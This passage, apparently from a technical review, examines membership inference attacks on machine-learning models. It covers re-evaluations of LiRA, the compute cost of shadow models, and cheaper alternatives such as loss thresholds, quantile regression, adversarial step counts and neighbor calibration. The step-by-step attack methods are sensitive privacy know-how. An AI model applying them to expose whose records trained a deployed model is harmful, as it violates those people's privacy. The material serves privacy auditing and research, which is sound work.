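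- Evaluators set the attack's threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which an outsider can't do.
- Half of the test records were members, whereas real training sets usually contain a small share of the population.
- Few evaluators checked whether the attack flags the same records when they repeat it.

To test the first criticism, the researchers trained models in up to three ways. The baseline copied the original LiRA setup. The second version added standard measures against overfitting, such as stronger data augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The third also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large dataset. They trained 256 models for each version, and each model served in turn as the target, with the others as shadow models.

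The loss ratio used to measure overconfidence is the average loss on test data divided by the average loss on training data. The table shows results for online LiRA with thresholds set on the target, as in earlier evaluations.

| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
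| CIFAR-10 | Transfer learning added | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Transfer learning added | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Transfer learning added | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | Baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | Less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

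The CIFAR-10 baseline has a gap of only 6 percentage points between training and test accuracy, but its loss on test images is 71 times its loss on training images. Ordinary good practice removed most of the leakage, though the measures against overfitting lowered test accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on purchases. Transfer learning improved accuracy wherever the researchers tried it.

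Across 41 configurations, the loss ratio correlated with LiRA's TPR at about 0.78. An owner can calculate the ratio without running an attack, but a low ratio doesn't guarantee safety. The purchase baseline had a ratio of only 1.7, but LiRA still identified 4.5% of its members.

For the second and third criticisms, the researchers set each target's threshold to the median of the thresholds that suited the other models. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when they aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. In the "shared variance" rows, LiRA uses one variance for all IN scores and one for all OUT scores, instead of estimating separate variances for each record.

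| Training | Version of LiRA | Average FPR achieved | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard | 0.002% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Baseline | Shared variance | 0.002% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Less overfitting | Standard | 0.033% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting | Shared variance | 0.002% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Transfer learning added | Standard | 0.017% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
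| Transfer learning added | Shared variance | 0.002% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

On the overfitted baseline, thresholds from the shadow models worked well and precision stayed high. On the better-trained models, standard LiRA's false-positive rate was on average 17 to 33 times higher than intended. The version of LiRA with a shared variance largely fixed this, so it would weaken less than the headline results suggest.

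These average precisions are also fragile because they rest on very few records. With transfer learning, LiRA flagged about 21 of the roughly 25,000 members per target. Precision is 100% on a target with no false positives, but if 1% of candidates are members, a single false positive among 25,000 non-members cuts it to about 18%. An average of 49% mixes targets with 100% precision and targets with very low precision, and an outsider could not tell which kind they were attacking.

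At an FPR of 0.1%, the low base rate of members caused most of the loss in precision. When 1% of the examples were members, precision on the CIFAR-10 baseline was 51%, whether the threshold came from the target or from the shadow models. Precision was 22% with less overfitting and 5% with transfer learning.

To check reproducibility, the researchers repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 twelve times with different random seeds. They counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an FPR of 0.001%, about half of the images flagged in either of two runs were flagged in both. Of the 4,833 images flagged in at least one run, 367 were flagged in all twelve.

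LiRA's ranking of the images was steadier. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83, and two runs' lists of the 500 most vulnerable images shared 330 images. Most of the images that dropped off a list ranked just below the cutoff.

### What survives the criticism

The re-evaluation strengthens the case for testing at low FPRs. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, then for most of these models even an FPR of 0.1% is too high to conclude confidently that a flagged candidate is a member.

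LiRA is also still useful for ranking records by risk and for estimating the most that a black-box attacker is likely to learn, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues recommend it for both. The criticism of thresholds applies mainly to outsiders, because an auditor who knows the true members can set the threshold on the target. The auditor can then report the result as an upper limit, as long as readers don't mistake it for what an outsider would achieve.

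The poor reproducibility is another reason not to treat the records flagged in one run as a complete list. But the runs involved newly trained models, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also point out that instability across runs does not mean a particular deployed model is safe. If a hospital's deployed model exposes a patient's record, the patient is not protected by the possibility that a retrained model might have exposed someone else.

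The original TPRs are less reliable as estimates of the danger from carefully trained models. In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues had accepted LiRA as reliable on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because an FPR of 0.001% gives a precision above 95% even when only one candidate in ten is a member. They rejected it as a realistic threat for other reasons, including the computation it requires and the targets' low accuracy by current standards. Their precision calculation assumes an FPR of 0.001%, which the re-evaluation shows an outsider can't count on achieving.

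Some leakage remained even in the best-trained CIFAR-10 models. LiRA's TPR of 0.5% was five times what guessing would achieve, and the shared-variance version reached 0.8%. The re-evaluation covered only small and medium-sized classifiers with plenty of training data. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues expect the risk to return when data is scarce or some classes are rare, as could easily happen with a hospital's model for patients with an uncommon disease.

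## What the shadow models cost

LiRA finds more members at low false-positive rates than the 2017 attack, but it usually needs hundreds of shadow models. The cost of either attack is roughly

total cost = N × c + q × p + a,

where N is the number of shadow models, c is the cost of training one, q is the number of queries the attacker pays for, p is the price of a query, and a is the cost of training the attack classifiers.

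Training a shadow model of the same type and size as the target takes about as much computation as training the target did, so training N of them takes roughly N times as much. If the hospital's model trains in an hour, 100 shadow models take about four days on the same machine and 256 take nearly eleven. If it trains in a week, 100 take almost two years and 256 take almost five. Shadow models train independently, so the attacker can split them across several machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. N should also include any models the attacker trains only to find suitable hyperparameters.

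The attack classifiers take little compute. In 2017 each was a small network with one hidden layer, and LiRA replaces them with fitted curves. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, timed offline LiRA on MNIST and found that training the shadow models took 14.22 of the 14.30 hours. One exception among the attacks they timed was Canary, a LiRA variant that runs an extra optimization during testing, where training took 8.57 hours and testing took 13.89.

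### The bill in 2017

The table shows how many shadow models Shokri and colleagues trained for each dataset. The last two columns are calculations that count one row for each training record and each held-out record.

| Dataset | Shadow models | Training records per model | Labeled rows | Average rows per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | up to 15,000 | up to 3,000,000 | up to 300,000 |
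| CIFAR-100 | 100 | up to 29,540 | up to 5,908,000 | up to 59,080 |
| Locations | 60 | 1,200 | 144,000 | 4,800 |
| MNIST | 50 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Adult | 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Texas hospital stays | 10 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The paper doesn't explain these choices. The 60 location models partly make up for the small training sets, since 10 models would have given each attack classifier only 800 rows on average.

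Queries were a larger part of the cost for models trained on Google's and Amazon's services. The services earned most of their revenue from queries and did not let customers download models, so an attacker had to pay to query the shadow models as well as the target. Collecting the 400,000 rows for the purchase experiment took 400,000 queries, and testing each record took one more.

Synthesizing the shadow data, 30,000 artificial shopping records, took about 4.7 million queries to the target before the attacker could train any shadow models. If the eight shadow models trained on this data had training and held-out sets of the usual size, querying them took another 160,000, and synthesis would account for about 97% of all queries. Salem and colleagues write that so many queries might alert the service, which could cut the attacker off before the search finished.

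### The bill for LiRA

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their LiRA experiments and report that a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 model took six minutes to train. At that rate, 256 models take about 26 hours. Du and colleagues report that a LiRA run on CIFAR-10 with the official code takes around six days on one A100, a GPU made for data centers. The next table gives their running times for online LiRA and the average per shadow model, which is the running time divided by 256.

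| Dataset | Hours for one run | Time per shadow model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2.94 | 41 seconds |
| Texas hospital stays | 3.38 | 48 seconds |
| MNIST | 14.40 | 3.4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 142.43 | 33 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 287.85 | 67 minutes |

The two estimates for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of more than five, so an auditor planning a budget would do better to time the training of one shadow model on their own equipment and multiply by the number of models needed.

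Each shadow model takes more compute to train on a larger dataset. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues trained only 64 shadow models, each on about half a million images. One pass through the training data for all 64 covers about 32 million images, roughly five times the 6.4 million for 256 CIFAR-10 models trained on 25,000 images each.

LiRA's extra queries, which use altered copies of each image, also add to the cost. On CIFAR-10, its true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate was 7.5% with two queries per image and 8.4% with 18, and using all 162 copies gave no further improvement. To test 50,000 images, an attacker would need 100,000 queries at two per image and 900,000 at 18. An attacker who pays per query might reasonably stop at two per image.

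### Why extra models help some attacks more than others

Shokri and colleagues state that more shadow models make the attack more accurate, but they tested only one number of shadow models per dataset. Carlini and colleagues point out that most earlier work on shadow models did the same, so it didn't measure how much adding models helped.

The 2017 attack pools the outputs of all its shadow models. One shadow model trained on purchase data supplies 20,000 labeled rows, which is plenty for one classifier to learn a simple boundary between members and non-members. A second model mostly adds more examples of the same pattern. Extra rows don't help when there is little pattern to find. The attack on the Adult dataset had an average of 200,000 rows per class and still did no better than guessing.

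Salem and colleagues varied the number of shadow models from 1 to 10 on Adult, locations and two versions of the purchase data, and found no significant difference in precision or recall. On CIFAR-100, their attack with one shadow model and one attack classifier had a precision and recall of 0.95. The 2017 attack, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94.

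Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, found the same with models that suggest the next word or symbol in a program. Their attack records how highly the model ranks each correct word or symbol in a file, summarizes the ranks in a histogram, and uses one classifier to label the file a member or non-member. Going from 2 to 10 shadow models made no discernible difference to accuracy, AUC, precision or recall. The researchers suggest that a few shadow models provide enough data for such a simple classifier.

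Neither experiment measured the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, and both used a single attack classifier for all classes when varying the number of shadow models. Extra shadow models may help the original version more, which trains one classifier per class. With only one shadow model, the classifiers for the rarest purchase classes would have to learn from about 60 rows each.

LiRA can't pool its data across records, because it estimates separate distributions for each one. A shadow model trained on 25,000 images gives only one score for any particular image, or one for each altered copy. With 256 shadow models, LiRA has 128 IN scores and 128 OUT scores per image.

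Small samples make these estimates unreliable. If n scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the typical error in their estimated mean is σ/√n, and the typical relative error in their estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)). The table applies these formulas to the OUT curve.

| Shadow models | OUT scores per record | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
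| 16 | 8 | 0.35σ | 53% |
| 64 | 32 | 0.18σ | 25% |
| 256 | 128 | 0.09σ | 13% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.04σ | 6% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of models roughly halves the errors, so the same improvement in precision keeps getting more expensive.

An underestimated variance is especially harmful at low FPRs. The hard record from the earlier LiRA example has OUT scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a target that did not train on it would give a score of 5 or more about once in 44 times. If the attacker has only eight OUT scores and they happen to lie close together, the estimated standard deviation might be 0.8, and the same score would appear to be a one-in-11,000 event. With eight scores, an underestimate at least this large would occur for about one record in 25. Across thousands of non-members, these underestimates would put many false positives among the attack's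 most confident answers.

LiRA's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Carlini and colleagues found that the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell quickly when they used fewer than 64 shadow models and rose only slowly beyond that. It was 8.4% with both 256 and 1,024 models. At six minutes each, the additional 768 models would take about 77 hours.

With fewer than 64 shadow models, LiRA did better when it shared variances across records, while still estimating each record's mean separately. The shared variances are wrong for records whose scores vary unusually much or little, but they are estimated from so many scores that chance has little effect on them. With enough models, estimating each record's variance separately is slightly better. With 1,024 models, sharing variances lowered the TPR from 8.4% to 7.9%.

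The number of shadow models beyond which the attack stops improving also depends on how much it has to estimate. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, using 484 fine-tuned copies of Pythia 1b, a language model with a billion parameters. They tested 10,000 texts and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%. Versions of LiRA that reduce each text to one average score performed best with 32 shadow models. Versions that use a separate score for each token (a word or part of a word) kept improving with more models.

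The most detailed version also estimates how the token scores vary together. For a text of 128 tokens, this means estimating 8,256 distinct variances and covariances, compared with one variance for the average score. Rossi and colleagues reduced the number of models needed by using a statistical method designed for small samples and estimating one set of variances and covariances for IN and OUT models together, which doubles the data available. Even so, with fewer than 16 models, the version with one average score and a shared variance performed slightly better than the more detailed ones.

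### When counting replaces a curve

Ye and colleagues' attack counts how many OUT models the target model outscores on a record instead of fitting a curve, which limits how low the attack's false positive rate can go.

Suppose the attacker has N OUT models, trained in the same way as the target on similar data but without the record. If the target did not train on the record either, all N + 1 models are equally likely to have the best score on it, so the target beats all N shadow models with probability 1/(N + 1). Requiring the target to beat all N is the strictest threshold that can still label any record a member, so N models can't resolve a false positive rate below about 1/N.

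An FPR of 0.1% therefore requires about 1,000 OUT models, and 0.001% requires about 100,000. At six minutes each, 1,000 models take about four days and 100,000 take about 14 months. At the 33 minutes per model implied by Du and colleagues' timing, 100,000 would take more than six years.

In Du and colleagues' tests, the counting attack had a TPR of 0.00% at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.001% on all four image datasets. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still higher than LiRA's in the offline setting, at 60.0% versus 58.1%.

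LiRA's fitted curves avoid this limit, and Carlini and colleagues say the curves let LiRA match Ye and colleagues' attack with 400 times fewer models. This reduction depends on the scores following a bell curve even far from the average, and a few hundred models provide almost no evidence of whether they do.

### One-off and recurring costs

The 2017 attack and offline LiRA do all their training once. Testing another record then takes almost no compute, although offline LiRA has to run it through the shadow models as well as the target.

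Online LiRA needs IN models for every record, so the attacker has to train new models when new records arrive. The training time per record depends heavily on how many records the attacker tests at once. At the training speed Carlini and colleagues report, 256 models take about 26 hours to train, whether the attacker tests one image or 50,000. For 50,000 images, that is less than two seconds per image.

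Suppose the hospital's auditor receives a new batch of records every month for a year, and each shadow model takes six minutes to train. Offline LiRA needs 256 models in total, or about 26 hours of training. Online LiRA needs 3,072 models, or nearly 13 days. The auditor could avoid up to half of the later training by reusing old models as OUT models, since none of them trained on the new records. Each batch would still need new IN models.

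An owner auditing a fixed training set can avoid most of this repeated work by testing all the records in one batch. Ordinary shadow models can also be reused against other targets, because their training does not depend on the target's outputs. If the hospital retrains its model with the same code and similar data, the old shadow models should remain useful. Shadow models trained on synthetic data from the search algorithm are the exception, because the attacker created that data by querying one particular target.

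Researchers use this flexibility to get more results from each model they train. Rossi and colleagues trained 64 models per setting in their main experiments and treated each in turn as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models, so 64 models gave them 64 tests. This design suits a study of how much a training procedure leaks, but an auditor assessing one deployed model still needs separate shadow models.

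The offline attack's lower cost can come with a large loss of power. The loss was at most 20% in Carlini and colleagues' tests, but Du and colleagues found much larger differences:

| Dataset | Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Offline LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.01% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.60% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.03% | 2.71% |
| Purchases | 11.33% | 0.06% |
| Texas hospital stays | 24.24% | 0.17% |

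The offline result on the purchase data is below the 0.1% expected from guessing. Du and colleagues gave the offline attacker a separate dataset, while the online attacker trained shadow models on the same pool of records as the target, so the two tests differ in their data as well as in the attack. Still, an auditor who chooses offline LiRA to save money can't assume it will perform nearly as well as the online version.

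### Weakened baselines in research

According to Du and colleagues, researchers now commonly test new attacks against LiRA with only 64 or 128 shadow models, because the recommended 256 take too much compute. They argue that this exaggerates the new attacks' advantage by making LiRA look weaker than it is. Du and colleagues are themselves promoting a rival attack that needs less compute, but they ran LiRA with all 256 models for their comparison.

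The effect of this shortcut is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found only small gains beyond 64 models. On MNIST, Du and colleagues found that online LiRA was substantially better with all 256 models, which took about 14 hours to train and run. A reader should therefore check how many shadow models the baseline used and, if there were few, whether it used shared variances. A comparison with equal computing budgets is fair, but the attack that does worse at that budget could still be stronger at its best.

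Evaluations of defenses can also underestimate leakage if they use too few shadow models. If a defense reduces the TPR of a 32-model attack to almost nothing, an attacker who trains 256 models may still succeed. Reporting the TPR for several numbers of shadow models would help, because a TPR that is still rising at the largest number suggests that the evaluation has underestimated the leakage.

Researchers can also reduce the computation needed for each shadow model. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, adapted LiRA to use explanations of a model's predictions instead of its confidence. They fine-tuned existing image models instead of training shadow models from scratch. This suits a target that was itself fine-tuned, but it tests only whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. They still left out some experiments because they lacked the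 computing power.

Training for less time is a riskier way to save computation. Rossi and colleagues trained 64 copies of PixelCNN++, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, with far fewer than the 5,000 passes over the data used in the original work. At false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, their attacks performed close to guessing, which the researchers attribute to undertraining. A fully trained version might leak much more, so the result is weak evidence that such image generators are safe.

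## Using one shadow model or none

Most of the computation in the attacks so far goes into training many shadow models. Salem and colleagues reduced the number to one and then to zero. They describe three attackers: the first has records from the target's population, the second has only an unrelated dataset, and the third trains no models.

### One shadow model and one classifier

The first attacker trains a single shadow model and labels its outputs as in the 2017 attack, but keeps only the three largest probabilities from each output, sorted from high to low. One small neural network is then trained on these probabilities for all classes together, so the attacker doesn't need to know a record's true class.

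On CIFAR-100 this attack did as well as the 2017 attack with 10 shadow models, with a precision and recall of 0.95.

Sorting lets the second attacker use unrelated data. A newsgroup classifier with 20 classes returns 20 probabilities and a CIFAR-100 classifier returns 100, so an attack classifier trained on whole vectors from one would not accept vectors from the other. The positions also mean different things, since the first number might be the probability of hockey in one model and of apples in the other. After sorting, a position shows only rank. The hospital's model might return (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) for a medium-dose patient and (0.95, 0.02, 0.03) for a low-dose patient, and both become (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). The attack classifier learns how concentrated the probabilities are for members, which can be similar in very different models. That would explain why newsgroup posts worked almost as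 well as images when Salem and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-100 model.

Unrelated data occasionally worked better than data from the same population as the target's training data. Against a newsgroup classifier, a shadow model trained on 10-class purchases gave a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for one trained on newsgroup posts. But on Google's service, replacing purchase data with location data lowered precision against the 100-class purchase model from 0.90 to 0.80, and recall from 0.89 to 0.78.

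These are average results, and the best of them come from a badly overfitted target. The CIFAR-100 model classified all its training images correctly but only 22% of new ones. Labeling every correctly classified image a member would have identified all the members, with a precision of about 0.82. When Salem and colleagues trained the target with dropout, the attack's precision fell to 0.61 and its recall to 0.60, and the target lost only one point of test accuracy.

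Even the result of 0.95 implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, that attack's precision is about 16%.

### A threshold from random inputs

The third attacker looks only at the target's highest probability and calls the record a member if it exceeds a threshold. Salem and colleagues found that no fixed threshold, such as 50%, worked on all their datasets, so they developed a way to choose one for each target:

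1. Generate 1,000 random inputs. For images, give each pixel a random value; for yes-or-no features, flip a coin for each one.
2. Query the target with these inputs and note the highest probability in each output.
3. Set the threshold at the value that the top 10% of these probabilities exceed.

The random inputs stand in for non-members. On CIFAR-100, the target's confidence was distributed similarly on random inputs and real non-members, and the attack worked well. It worked poorly on the 10-class purchase data. The researchers could not use the method on census records or newsgroup posts, because the features in those datasets have no clear range to draw random values from.

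On the datasets that could be tested, the third attack was only slightly worse than the other two, mainly in precision. However, if random inputs behaved exactly like non-members, setting the threshold at their top 10% would give an FPR of 10%. With one member per hundred candidates, precision could then be at most about 9%, even if the attack found every member. A stricter percentile would lower the FPR only to the extent that random inputs resemble real records, which an attacker without real non-members can't check.

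### A threshold on the loss

In the loss attack of Yeom and colleagues, the attacker also trains no models but needs the record's true class and the model's average training loss. The attacker labels a record a member if its loss is below that average. If the hospital reported an average training loss of 0.10, the attacker would label a patient a member whenever the model gave the correct dose a probability above e^(−0.10), or about 0.90.

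This threshold correctly labels nearly all of an overfitted model's training examples as members, but it also labels many non-members as members. Recall was above 0.99 on both CIFAR datasets. The attack's recall and precision together imply a false-positive rate of about 14% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on CIFAR-10.

Yeom and colleagues also worked out the attack for models that predict a number. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a dose in milligrams, and its errors follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 mg for patients in the training data and 2 mg for others. An attacker who knows both figures should call a patient a member when the error is less than 1.36 mg in either direction, because the two curves cross there. This gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 50%. Developers often publish only one standard error, and an attacker who knows only the 1 mg figure can use it as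 the threshold, for a TPR of 68% and an FPR of 38%. Knowing the second figure as well increases the difference between TPR and FPR only from 30 to 32 percentage points.

A stricter loss threshold doesn't help, because easy non-members also have very low losses. On Carlini and colleagues' example CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss attack did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

The loss attack is much better at recognizing non-members than members, and *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* uses this to estimate how well LiRA would do. Across 10 image-classifier architectures and four datasets, the loss attack's true-negative rate (the share of non-members it correctly labels) predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. An owner can get this rough estimate without training any shadow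 models. The estimate applies to the model as a whole and doesn't identify the exposed records. It is also too coarse for well-trained models, because LiRA's TPR against the less overfitted CIFAR-10 models in the 2026 re-evaluation was below 3%, which is smaller than the typical error.

### Quantile regression

A single threshold for all records fails because it ignores how hard each record is to predict. LiRA estimates that difficulty using many shadow models. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* proposes learning it from the target model's outputs on other records instead. The attacker trains one model to predict a separate threshold for each record.

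1. Choose α, the FPR to aim for.
2. Collect records that were not in the target's training data. A random sample of the population will do if the target trained on only a small part of it.
3. Query the target with each one and calculate a score s, the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. An attacker who sees only probabilities can use the difference between their logarithms, which is the same number.
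4. Train a regression model q that takes a record and predicts the score that only a fraction α of similar non-members would exceed.
5. To test a record, query the target with it and call it a member if its score is at least q.

Ordinary regression minimizes squared error, which makes it predict averages. To predict the value that a fraction α of scores exceed, the attacker minimizes the pinball loss instead:

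PB(q, s) = max{ α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q) }.

The loss is the distance between a score and the predicted threshold, multiplied by α if the score is below the threshold and by 1 − α if it is above. With α at 1%, a score above the threshold adds 99 times as much loss as one the same distance below, so training raises the threshold until few scores exceed it.

For example, suppose α is 10% and the attacker has ten non-member patients with similar unusual symptoms, whose scores are −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4. The table gives the total pinball loss for three possible thresholds.

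| Threshold | Loss from scores below it | Loss from scores above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

Every threshold from 1 to 4 gives the lowest total, and exactly one patient in ten exceeds any threshold between those values. Suppose the regression sets the threshold at 2 for these patients and at 6 for textbook cases. If the target gives an unusual patient a score of 3 and a textbook patient a score of 5, the attack labels only the unusual patient a member.

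The paper proves that the attack's FPR equals α if the regression reaches the lowest possible expected pinball loss, its predictions can all shift by a constant, and the scores vary continuously. If the FPR differed from α, adding some constant to every threshold would correct it and reduce the pinball loss, so the loss could not have been at its minimum. A regression trained on limited data only approximates this minimum, so an auditor should still measure the FPR on non-members not used to train the regression.

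The guarantee also holds only on average over non-members. LiRA estimates how differently trained models would score the same record, while quantile regression estimates how one model scores similar records. Quantile regression may therefore set a poor threshold for a patient whose symptoms resemble nobody else's in the attacker's data. The attack would also fail if the regression predicted the target model's score exactly on every record, including members, because comparing the two scores would then reveal nothing about membership.

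### How quantile regression compares with LiRA

The next table compares the attacks on ResNet-50 targets at an FPR of 0.1%. It gives the precision that the paper reports and, in brackets, the TPR which that precision implies when half the records are members.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 60.9% (0.2%) | 65.8% (0.2%) | 46.8% (0.1%) |
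| LiRA, 2 shadow models | 83.2% (0.5%) | 98.7% (7.3%) | 56.0% (0.1%) |
| LiRA, 8 shadow models | 93.7% (1.5%) | 99.0% (9.7%) | 98.7% (7.8%) |
| Quantile regression | 64.5% (0.2%) | 85.4% (0.6%) | 99.6% (27.7%) |

On ImageNet, quantile regression found more than three times as many members as LiRA with eight shadow models. The researchers did not have the computing power to run LiRA with 64, as Carlini and colleagues had. On both CIFAR datasets, LiRA beat the regression even with two shadow models, perhaps because the regression had only 25,000 images to learn from.

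One quantile regression took about 30 minutes on a GPU for CIFAR and 16 hours for ImageNet. Including the hyperparameter search, the totals were 4 and 128 hours. The best settings were similar for all three datasets, so later users may be able to skip most of the search. It is doubtful that the method saves time on CIFAR, because half an hour is enough to train five shadow models at the six minutes per model that Carlini and colleagues report, although the two papers may have used different hardware. The method makes more sense for large targets, where training shadow models takes a lot of compute, because the regression model can be much smaller than the target and the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture.

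Across eight tabular datasets, including census data, quantile regression had higher precision than LiRA with 64 shadow models on four and lower precision on the other four.

The paper also suggests choosing between attacks, without knowing any members, by calculating the pinball loss of each attack's thresholds on non-members and picking the attack with the lowest loss. This usually identified the better attack but is less reliable at strict thresholds. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an FPR of 0.1%, quantile regression had a slightly lower pinball loss than LiRA with eight models (0.0213 against 0.0215), but its precision was 66%, compared with 95% for LiRA.

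### Classes missing from the auditor's data

Some auditors can't collect the records they most want to test. For example, someone checking whether an image model was trained on child sexual abuse material can't legally gather examples to train shadow models. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem by removing whole classes from the attacker's data and then testing the attack on records from those classes.

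A shadow model that has never seen a class gives it a probability near zero. Almost any confidence from the target then looks like evidence of membership, so LiRA wrongly labels many non-members as members. A quantile regression doesn't have to classify anything. It can learn, for instance, that the target tends to be less confident about cluttered images and apply this to a new class. Thaker and colleagues also changed the score to the difference between the two highest logits so that the attack would not need the true class.

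They grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes and removed one at a time. At an FPR of 1%, quantile regression had an average TPR of 3.8% on the missing class, compared with 1.4% for LiRA with 16 shadow models. For one class, its TPR was 11 times as high as LiRA's. The figures for individual classes are noisy because each class had only 500 non-members, so an FPR of 1% allows five false positives. The advantage was small on CINIC-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Quantile regression's TPR was up to twice that of RMIA, a more recent shadow-model attack, on Texas hospital records and up to six times as high on newsgroup posts.

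On ImageNet, the TPR on missing classes stayed at about 3.8% whether the researchers removed 100 of the 1,000 classes or 900. With no classes missing, the TPR was 9.0%. The original paper's precision implies a TPR of 38% at the same FPR. The change of score may explain part of this difference, but either way, an auditor should not expect to match the original ImageNet result.

The guarantee about false positives doesn't automatically extend to a missing class, but Thaker and colleagues prove that it does if the shift from the attacker's data to the new data follows a simple linear relationship in the features the regression has learned. In their estimates, this condition fitted ImageNet best and CINIC-10 worst, in line with the attack results. An auditor with no non-members from the missing class can't check whether the condition holds.

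### Counting the steps to a mistake

In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) score a record by how many steps an algorithm needs to turn it into an adversarial example, which is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify it. Their attack calls the record a member if the count exceeds a threshold.

The algorithm depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who sees the model's probabilities tries small changes to the image in random directions and keeps those that lower the true class's probability, for up to 300 steps. An attacker who sees only the predicted label starts from an image that the target model already assigns to another class and moves along the boundary between the classes toward the original image. An attacker who has the model's parameters calculates which changes increase the loss fastest.

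In the researchers' tests, members usually took more steps, though the reason is unclear. In the paper's introduction, they attribute the difference to members being closer to the boundary between classes, but a shorter distance should normally take fewer steps.

Xue and colleagues tested four architectures on three image datasets, with 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members each time. When the target returned probabilities, the step count had a higher AUC than three simpler scores (highest probability, entropy and modified entropy) in 7 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, with an AUC of 0.752 compared with 0.695 for the best simpler score. With labels only, the step count beat a measure of the distance to the boundary in 9 of the 12, mostly by less than 0.02. The largest improvement overall required the target's parameters. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUC was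 0.961, compared with 0.892 for the loss.

The paper does not compare the attack with LiRA, on the grounds that the comparison would be unfair to methods that train no models, and its tables contain only accuracy and AUC. Since the attack uses one threshold for all records, it probably has the loss attack's weakness at low false-positive rates. An easy image can take many steps to misclassify even if the target model was not trained on it.

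The attack also saves less computation as the number of records grows. Using probabilities, it took 0.71 seconds per image, while training one shadow model took about 30 minutes. Testing 50,000 images would take nearly 10 hours, about as long as training 20 shadow models. Using only labels, at 3.8 seconds per image, it would take more than two days. Each image also needs many queries, which matters if the attacker pays for them or the service monitors for unusual activity.

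### Similar records in place of shadow models

LiRA's offline version uses shadow models only to estimate what score a record would get from a model that had not trained on it. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) estimates that score by querying the target model with similar records, called neighbors. Some attacks on language models do the same with altered versions of a text.

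The attacker finds or creates n neighbors of the record, queries the target with each, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The attacker then compares the record's score with this distribution, as in offline LiRA. Suppose the target gives the record a score of 5 and its five neighbors scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The neighbors' scores have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so the record's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, a non-member would score this high about once in 200 times.

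The neighbors must be similar to the record, but not too similar, because a model that has memorized a photograph may also be very confident about a near-copy. If the neighbors had scored 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the record would be only 0.3 standard deviations above their mean and would look like an ordinary non-member. The right distance varies by record, and Rita and colleagues found no reliable way to determine it in advance.

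They tried using the most similar images of the same class from the test set as neighbors. They also tried using variations of each image, which the image generator Stable Diffusion created by adding noise and then removing it.

They also developed a version for auditors who control the training. It queries the neighbors on a copy of the target saved early in training, before the model has memorized much, and queries the record itself on the finished model. This lets the attack use closer neighbors. On CIFAR-100 with neighbors from the test set, this version raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 74.9% to 99.0%.

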